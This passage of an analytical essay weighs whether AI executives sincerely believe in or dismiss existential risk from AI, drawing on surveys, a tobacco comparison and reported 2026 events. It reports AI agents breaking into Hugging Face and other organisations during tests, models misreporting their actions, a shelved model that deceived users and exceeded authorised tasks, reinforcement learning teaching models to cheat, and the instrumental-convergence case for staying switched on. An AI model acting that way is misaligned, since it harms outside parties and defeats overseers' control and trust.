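LeCun's dismissal rests more on a technical argument than Huang's does. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a draft collection of quotations that warns of strong selection bias, includes four of his statements from 2018 to 2023. In the first, LeCun argued that the desire to take over the world is "correlated with testosterone" rather than linked to intelligence. If he is right, making a machine more intelligent will not by itself make it want power.

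LeCun expected mistakes. In 2019, he compared AI to early jetliners that lost their wings, but denied that there was a high risk of accidentally building an existential threat to humanity. In 2023, he said that people greatly underestimated their ability to make AI behave as intended. He also opposed a proposed pause in AI research but was willing to let governments regulate products.

His critics reply that a machine could seek power without desiring it for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2018 that a highly intelligent system whose objectives differed from ours would achieve its own at our expense. In 2023, Hinton said that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that more control helps with almost any other goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Staying switched on would help in the same way, because a machine that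 is off cannot finish its task.

The Hugging Face attack supports the critics on this point. The agents hacked another company because they were trying to complete a test, and they needed no lust for power to do it. The attack does not refute LeCun's conclusion, because people discovered it and it came nowhere near a takeover. But it makes the absence of a human-like drive to dominate less reassuring than he took it to be.

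LeCun's position changed little between 2018 and 2023. This consistency is a modest sign of sincerity, since someone who spoke only to please an audience might have changed their message as public opinion changed. But all four statements date from his time at Meta, so we can't tell from them whether his job influenced his view. AI also improved enormously over those years, and his view may have stayed the same because it was right all along or because he didn't respond to the evidence.

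Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, was also a sceptic at first. In 2018, he said that scenarios of runaway superintelligence were unrealistic and incompatible with how researchers then built AI. In 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training very large AI systems. He argued that because experts disagreed, nobody knew whether AI could be dangerous, so society should protect itself.

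In 2018 Bengio held a view close to LeCun's while working as a university professor, so an expert could hold that view without being paid by Meta. Bengio later changed his mind, which shows that a leading sceptic could find reasons to reconsider, but doesn't prove that LeCun is wrong.

### Planes, cars and accidents people survive

Huang, LeCun and Zuckerberg have all compared AI to earlier forms of transport. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that people built aeroplanes before they worked on flight safety, and would never have built one if they had focused on safety first. Huang has argued that AI can become safer as it advances, as cars did. The comparison is more useful than a percentage estimate of the risk because it shows that these builders expect AI to fail in ways that people will notice, survive and fix.

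So far, events partly support them. OpenAI's agents escaped, outside researchers investigated, and within about two months Nvidia was selling a possible remedy. Engineers who study a real failure also learn things they might not have predicted.

But learning from accidents requires an accurate account of what happened, and some AI agents misreported what they had done, whereas a crashed aeroplane doesn't alter its flight recorder. It also requires that people be able to recover from the first serious failure. Car makers could add seat belts after thousands of fatal crashes because there were still plenty of people to design and wear them. If a failure of advanced AI could be irreversible, Huang's preference for regulating actual rather than hypothetical harm would keep regulators from acting in time. CFCs posed a milder version of this problem, since much of the damage was unavoidable by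 the time anyone could measure it.

Some sceptics draw the opposite lesson from this uncertainty. In a later survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng's objection that the future is too uncertain for people to consider such concerns usefully. They reply that it can be possible to prepare for something that is hard to predict. They also answer a popular comparison between fearing AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Since companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable, the two writers suggest that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

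### The comparison with tobacco

In 2018, the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that companies could use doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, the way cigarette makers had used doubts about whether smoking causes cancer. He distinguished scepticism that aims to improve understanding from "politicized" scepticism, which people express publicly for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. Politicized scepticism overlaps with reputation-driven dismissal. Baum acknowledged that one statement could have both purposes, and he took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

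Baum thought the tactic could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. Doctors who had no part in making cigarettes could assess their dangers, but many of the people best placed to assess the dangers of AI are building it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

Uncertainty about superintelligence is also harder to resolve. Climate scientists can start from well-understood physics, but there is no comparably simple theory of intelligence, and a realistic test of a dangerous superintelligence might be catastrophic. Some AI developers also own search engines or social networks, so they have more direct influence over public opinion than cigarette companies did.

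Companies could use doubts that computer scientists already hold. Computer scientists became wary of grand predictions after earlier ones failed and funding collapsed, in periods known as AI winters. Baum warned that others could exploit this honest scepticism. Cigarette companies had done something similar when they found Clarence Cook Little, a scientist who already doubted the evidence against smoking.

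Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism in 2018. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack scholars who disagreed with them. Only two of 45 projects working on human-like general intelligence dismissed its risks. He expected companies to have a stronger motive to cast doubt on the danger if regulation threatened large profits.

The profits have since arrived, and Huang has publicly questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. Zuckerberg's dinner with Musk also had a political purpose. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. But he and his researchers argued in private that superintelligence was still a long way off, which fits his public view that the fears were more hysterical than valid. Metz's account is therefore evidence that Zuckerberg cared about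 reputation, but not that his private view differed from his public one. Metz also describes people at the dinner wondering whether Musk believed his own warnings or was posturing.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest for the AI industry as a whole. The cigarette companies agreed on a common defence in the 1950s and kept it up for decades, so a smoker in 1960 heard mostly reassurance from them. AI executives contradict one another in public, so outsiders hear both sides from people who build the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have all warned that AI could slip out of human control.

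### Sceptics with less to gain

Many people who doubt the danger have no AI company to protect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents clustered into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The first group tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe.

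Field's survey found little difference in scepticism between industry professionals and academics. If money explained most of the scepticism, people in industry should have been much more sceptical. Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, industry professionals averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.57. Academics were slightly more confident than industry professionals that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.93 against 2.71).

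These results support the view that many sceptics are sincere, although academics may also want to protect their field's reputation and funding. The survey was small. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The industry group was only about a sixth of the sample, so the small gap between it and the academics could be due to chance.

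The survey's least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though it is central to the case against LeCun's argument. A sceptic who has never considered the main counterargument may be completely honest, but an outsider can learn little about the danger from their confidence.

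Unfamiliarity may also result from scepticism, because people seldom study a danger they think is imaginary. The most concerned participants also had a gap in their knowledge, knowing slightly less about practical machine learning. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, so an expert can think the danger is exaggerated without thinking it is negligible.

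## AI laboratories that warn of danger and keep building

In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI laboratories asked their industry to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models.

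Of the builders in the seven historical cases, only the molecular biologists had raised an alarm about their own work, and they paused the experiments they feared. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say that AI could cause human extinction, but they continue to build it. They may be dismissing the possibility that they cannot control it. A company that keeps building implies that it will control the danger in time, and that claim can be as sincere, self-serving or wrong as a claim that no danger exists.

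Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow people's intentions better. But when a more powerful model fails to follow them, the damage can be worse. Both companies also hope that future models will work out how to make their successors safe.

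### From the extinction statement to calls for a slower pace

In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among more than 350 researchers and executives who signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The leaders' tone then became more optimistic. Obsolete quotes Altman in November 2023: "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The only drawback he named in an essay the following September was disruption to jobs. In October 2024, Amodei published 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Investors, lawyers and regulators may have pushed both men toward optimism, or the two may have changed their minds as they watched the technology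 develop.

In January 2026, Amodei warned of the dangers again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he doubted whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. But he also wrote that the belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling, and that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which he called the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn a "trap" that makes restraint very difficult. Few executives in the historical cases described their own conflict of interest so plainly.

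On July 28, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Signing required little of a company, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down later without promising to slow down now.

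Pachocki went further on September 6. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as believing that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that six days later Amodei published an essay with a three-part plan for slowing the industry and committed Anthropic to the first part without waiting for its rivals. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, wanted more and pointed to Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

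By September, leaders at both companies had publicly withdrawn much of the reassurance. They no longer claimed they could manage the danger however fast they built, but still claimed they could manage it without stopping entirely. This remaining claim is the one to test with the signals.

### Why a worried company might keep building

Amodei's long-standing answer is a "race to the top". As Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, describes it, a safety-conscious laboratory should build the most powerful AI first so that it can set norms for the others. In simplified form,

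benefit of staying in the race = chance of catastrophe if the company leaves − chance of catastrophe if it stays

Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they leave the field and 18% if they stay and spread better safety methods. They could then consistently believe both that AI might kill everyone and that they should build it. So the fact that they keep building is poor evidence that their warnings are insincere.

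The weak point is the difference of two percentage points, which is too small for anyone to measure. The 18% also has to include the risk from any extra haste that the company's presence causes among its rivals. If three laboratories each stay because each thinks it is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. The belief is also very profitable, so it is a good candidate for a motivated belief like the one that may have misled the mortgage insiders.

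Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September, wrote that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon added that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive and helped justify pushing ahead.

The US government has encouraged the same reasoning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

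### What staff say when they are not selling

Critics suspect that the laboratories' warnings are marketing, or that their reassurances about control are for show. Insiders should be calmer among themselves than their leaders are in public if the first suspicion is right, and more worried than their leaders admit if the second is. Almost all the available testimony is evidence against the suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

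Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Coxon also claimed that executives who sound cautious in public express the same fears in private (Harici, 2026). Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic then supported parts of Coxon's account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

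If Marks is right, Anthropic is the reverse of the tobacco companies, where scientists accepted the danger and executives publicly denied it. But this is one person's impression, and safety researchers probably talk most to colleagues who share their concerns. Little of this is secret. Anyone can read Hubinger's view that there is no adequate plan, which is bleaker than a typical company announcement.

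Coxon's resignation is good evidence of sincerity because it meant giving up shares in Anthropic. Employees there receive their shares after six months, and Coxon left after four. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have had a strong reason to stay another eight weeks. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The resignation post drew more than 115 million views, so fame could have been some compensation.

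Coxon's sincere beliefs were less damaging to Anthropic than the headlines implied. Coxon told Axios that they had never seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. This was a well-placed observer's forecast, not a report of a known fault like the Dow Corning memo about ruptured implants. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safety research at Anthropic and resigned in February, was even vaguer. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes Sharma's complaint of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", but gives no example of a decision that went wrong.

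An earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), mainly concerned OpenAI. It stated that AI companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from discussing it. Thirteen current and former employees signed, eleven of them from OpenAI. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

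They alleged that companies were withholding information but did not reveal it, so outsiders could not tell whether it was alarming. The missing names are evidence of a fear of reprisal. That fear, or at least a wish for privacy, persisted in 2026. In the list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" that akrolsmir (2026) saved on its first day, 267 of 1,134 people (24%) are anonymous, although some of the industry's most senior people had signed openly.

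The best evidence of a gap came in November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with those debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several people at AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

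This last complaint matters most for judging the leaders' sincerity, because it implies that they feel more in control than their specialists think they should. It is also hard to weigh, because Mills's sources were anonymous, and employees who are frightened are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. "Many" could also mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Other insiders thought the problem was fixable.

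The models that frightened the staff had not yet been released when the two companies replied. Neither company denied that a problem existed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

In an email of May 2015, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He wrote this months before OpenAI existed, so the company did not invent the race argument later to satisfy investors. But Musk was rich and feared AI, and Altman wanted his help, so Altman had a reason to sound worried even in private.

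### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

A company's warnings of danger are weak evidence of sincerity unless it gives something up. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such sacrifices in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much those sacrifices were worth and who else would have made them.

| Act | What the company gave up | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning in August | Two weeks of one kind of training | Public alarm over the attack on Hugging Face |
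| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models from September 20 to October 1 | Eleven days of work on those models | A research model had just gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Several weeks of sales | Customers dislike a model that deceives them |
| Anthropic delays the first stage of training for a recent model | Time, though it has not said how much | Better security also protects a valuable product from thieves |

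Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. According to Mills, it drives much of the recent progress and also trains models to cheat for higher scores, so pausing it was a relevant precaution. But the September pause, described in OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, lasted only about 3% of a year. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28, ten days after announcing the first pause, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

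A company that cared only about its reputation would probably also have paused, given the public attention. If 90% of sincerely worried companies and 70% of those concerned only with their reputation would pause for two weeks after such an incident, a worried company is only about 1.3 times as likely to pause as the other kind.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is better evidence of sincerity. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up a planned launch for an unflattering reason, during a close race and before its share offering. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Business customers would also complain about these safety problems, so a company that did not fear human extinction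 might have made the same choice. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Decisive evidence would be an act that only a worried company would choose, such as leaving a finished, well-behaved and profitable model unreleased for a year because nobody could explain why it behaved well. Neither company has announced anything like that.

### The share offering and the founders' pledges

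Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026. A month earlier, Nolan had pointed out that US rules would require both companies to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Because disclosure is required, a mention of catastrophe would be weak evidence of alarm, as it was in the oil companies' warnings to shareholders. But if a company described the danger much more mildly to investors than its chief executive did in essays, one of those accounts would be tailored to its audience.

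The filing also set out what the founders stand to gain. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that they could do so without losing the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The pledge weakens the simplest explanation, that they talk about safety to get rich. But a founder with $10 billion in shares would still keep $2 billion, and someone who wants to give away a fortune has as much reason as anyone to want a large one. The founders would also keep control of a powerful technology, which may matter more to them than money.

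The pledges are weak evidence about the dismissal. Generous people can be overconfident about what they can control, and the founders would owe the same 80% whether or not Anthropic's models stayed safe.

### Conditions for stopping

The laboratories state their conditions in safety frameworks, where each company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and committed to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. This was more precise than DuPont's promise about CFCs because Anthropic described levels of danger in advance.

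Competition has since weakened such promises. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge and would now consider delaying development only if its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and the company was ahead of its competitors.

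A safety commitment is much less likely to bind a company if it applies only when the company is ahead of its rivals. Suppose a real danger would trigger Anthropic's original commitment 90% of the time. If Anthropic is one of three equal competitors, each ahead a third of the time, the revised commitment would bind it only 30% of the time (0.9 × 1/3). A company that privately expected danger could therefore sign the revised version far more comfortably than the original.

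Anthropic can reply that if it stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. That may be true, and revising the promise may have been more honest than keeping one it no longer intended to honour. But the change came when keeping the promise was beginning to require larger sacrifices, which is when a developer's adherence to its stated conditions is the most informative about its sincerity.

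The tests that DuPont's promise failed also apply to the current frameworks. The Rundown's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) asks what findings would trigger a slowdown at Anthropic and who checks the company's judgement. OpenAI's November post is firmer on some points: a model now has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An engineer can measure the halt time, but the company that wants to sell the model still mostly decides whether it is safe enough to proceed.

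### Laws that would bind everyone

If a worried company keeps building because of competition, it should welcome a law that makes its competitors stop too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories as unable to slow down alone without falling behind. How a laboratory lobbies on such laws is therefore a fairer test of its sincerity than whether it keeps building.

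OpenAI and Google did badly on this test in 2024. Both campaigned against California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. Obsolete calls the bill the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States and argues that few of the companies' objections survive scrutiny. A defender could answer that a state law would not have bound Chinese developers, and that a company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. Anthropic sought amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

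Amodei has since gone further. Lockwood quotes his January essay on the commercial race between AI companies, in which he writes, "I believe the only solution is legislation". OpenAI has also shifted its position. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces its endorsement of the July statement, which accepts that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". Supporting a possible future law is much easier than supporting a bill awaiting the governor's signature, so how the companies respond to the next binding bill will be a better test of their sincerity than either statement.

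### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

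The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

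These accounts can both be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and also be glad to lose the people who broke it. To weigh them, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to receive it, and whether OpenAI has treated other breaches of the same rule as severely. In 2024, Hilton and colleagues asked companies to let staff take their concerns to a suitable independent organisation as long as trade secrets stayed protected. OpenAI and the three researchers seem to disagree about where the exception for trade secrets begins.

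Whoever is right about the firings, employees who do not know exactly why their colleagues were fired may avoid METR altogether, and outsiders would then learn less about whether OpenAI's models are safe. OpenAI could limit this damage by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators.

Anthropic looks more tolerant, since Hubinger and Marks both criticised the industry's position publicly while employed there, but their views were close to their chief executive's and so were easy to tolerate. Technology companies can also get rid of a safety team without firing anyone for speaking out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in the team, underfund it and eventually dissolve it, announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

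### Whether the warnings are marketing

Huang's suggestion that people who predict doom have ulterior motives is part of an older argument that the laboratories' warnings are advertising or a bid for favourable rules. Quartz expressed this suspicion when it described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The argument has several premises that need separate answers.

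Leaders of the largest technology firms have mostly not spread fear of AI. This is evidence against the view that such fear generally helps the companies that sell AI by making it sound powerful to investors. Obsolete examined these leaders' statements in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and found that Musk was the only current head of one who explicitly called AI an existential risk. The others mostly dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, for example, was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches humans across the board.

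The comparison is imperfect because Apple and Amazon have other things to sell, while much of a laboratory's value depends on the belief that its models will transform the world. Fear could therefore help a laboratory and hurt a conglomerate. It is harder to see how asking for slower development helps a company whose investors are paying for growth. Investors did buy Anthropic's shares in November, two months after Amodei's warning, but nobody can tell whether they did so because of the warning or despite it.

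One explanation for the warnings is that the companies want rules that suit them. In one version of this theory, talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. In another, big companies want regulations that small rivals cannot afford. The California bill fits the second version poorly, because it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have fallen mainly on the largest companies. OpenAI and Google opposed it, which is some evidence that they weren't seeking regulation to shut out competitors, but also some evidence that their appeals for regulation were insincere.

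Some evidence suggests that the leaders of AI laboratories believe their own warnings and don't make them just as marketing. Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to advertise at the time. He became more cheerful as OpenAI approached profitability, the opposite of what we would expect if his warnings were marketing. An employee at one of the laboratories, who had discussed the founders' fears with them in private, told Obsolete, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern."

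The warning was useful to OpenAI from the beginning, so its early date does not rule out self-interest. A promise to build AI carefully attracts donors and recruits only if they think careless AI is dangerous. But people with no laboratory to promote have reported similar fears. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control.

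Some sceptics about the danger also reject the theory that the warnings are marketing. Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent, guesses that the laboratories' leaders sincerely but mistakenly hold a technological faith in which superintelligent AI will "either heal the world or destroy it".

A warning made for profit can still be true, though many critics rely on the unstated assumption that it can't. Rothmans's 1958 admission about lung cancer was a commercial move, but it was correct. Smokers did have good reason to doubt the company's suggestion that its cigarettes were the ones to buy. Similarly, when an AI laboratory presents itself as the careful one, an outsider can take its warnings seriously while distrusting the implied reassurance about its own models.

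### The leaders' record as forecasters

Until 2026, many people also dismissed AI executives' predictions as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders generally expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

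Forecasters underestimated AI's progress and revenue by large margins. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had produced a proof for one of those problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

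This good record gives outsiders a reason to believe executives about what AI will soon be able to do. But executives' position helps them forecast. They see their strongest models months before anyone else, and they are partly forecasting their own plans, because they decide how much to spend on the next models. Some of the forecasts Todd graded were also his own, though he counted his misses.

The executives' forecasting record is weaker evidence about danger than about capability, because none of the scored questions was about harm. Predicting a catastrophe requires judging how capable AI will be and whether people will keep control of it, and executives have earned some trust on capability. Powerful systems are arriving roughly when they predicted, which makes both halves of their message more urgent but doesn't show which half is right. Their accuracy does weaken the case of anyone who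 thought AI was safe because it would progress slowly.

Amodei's warning about the internet will be only a partial test. It has a date, so people can check in September 2027 whether a swarm of agents was capable of such an attack. But he said the attack might happen unless companies did more about safety. If it doesn't happen, he can credit the safeguards, and his critics can call the warning another failed prediction.

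The relevant evidence on control is how well the laboratories have contained the systems they already have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Both companies had evidently expected their test environments to hold. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the models' guardrails for the tests. This makes the failures less alarming as a guide to how released products behave, but it raises more concern about how carefully the laboratories handle their most capable systems.
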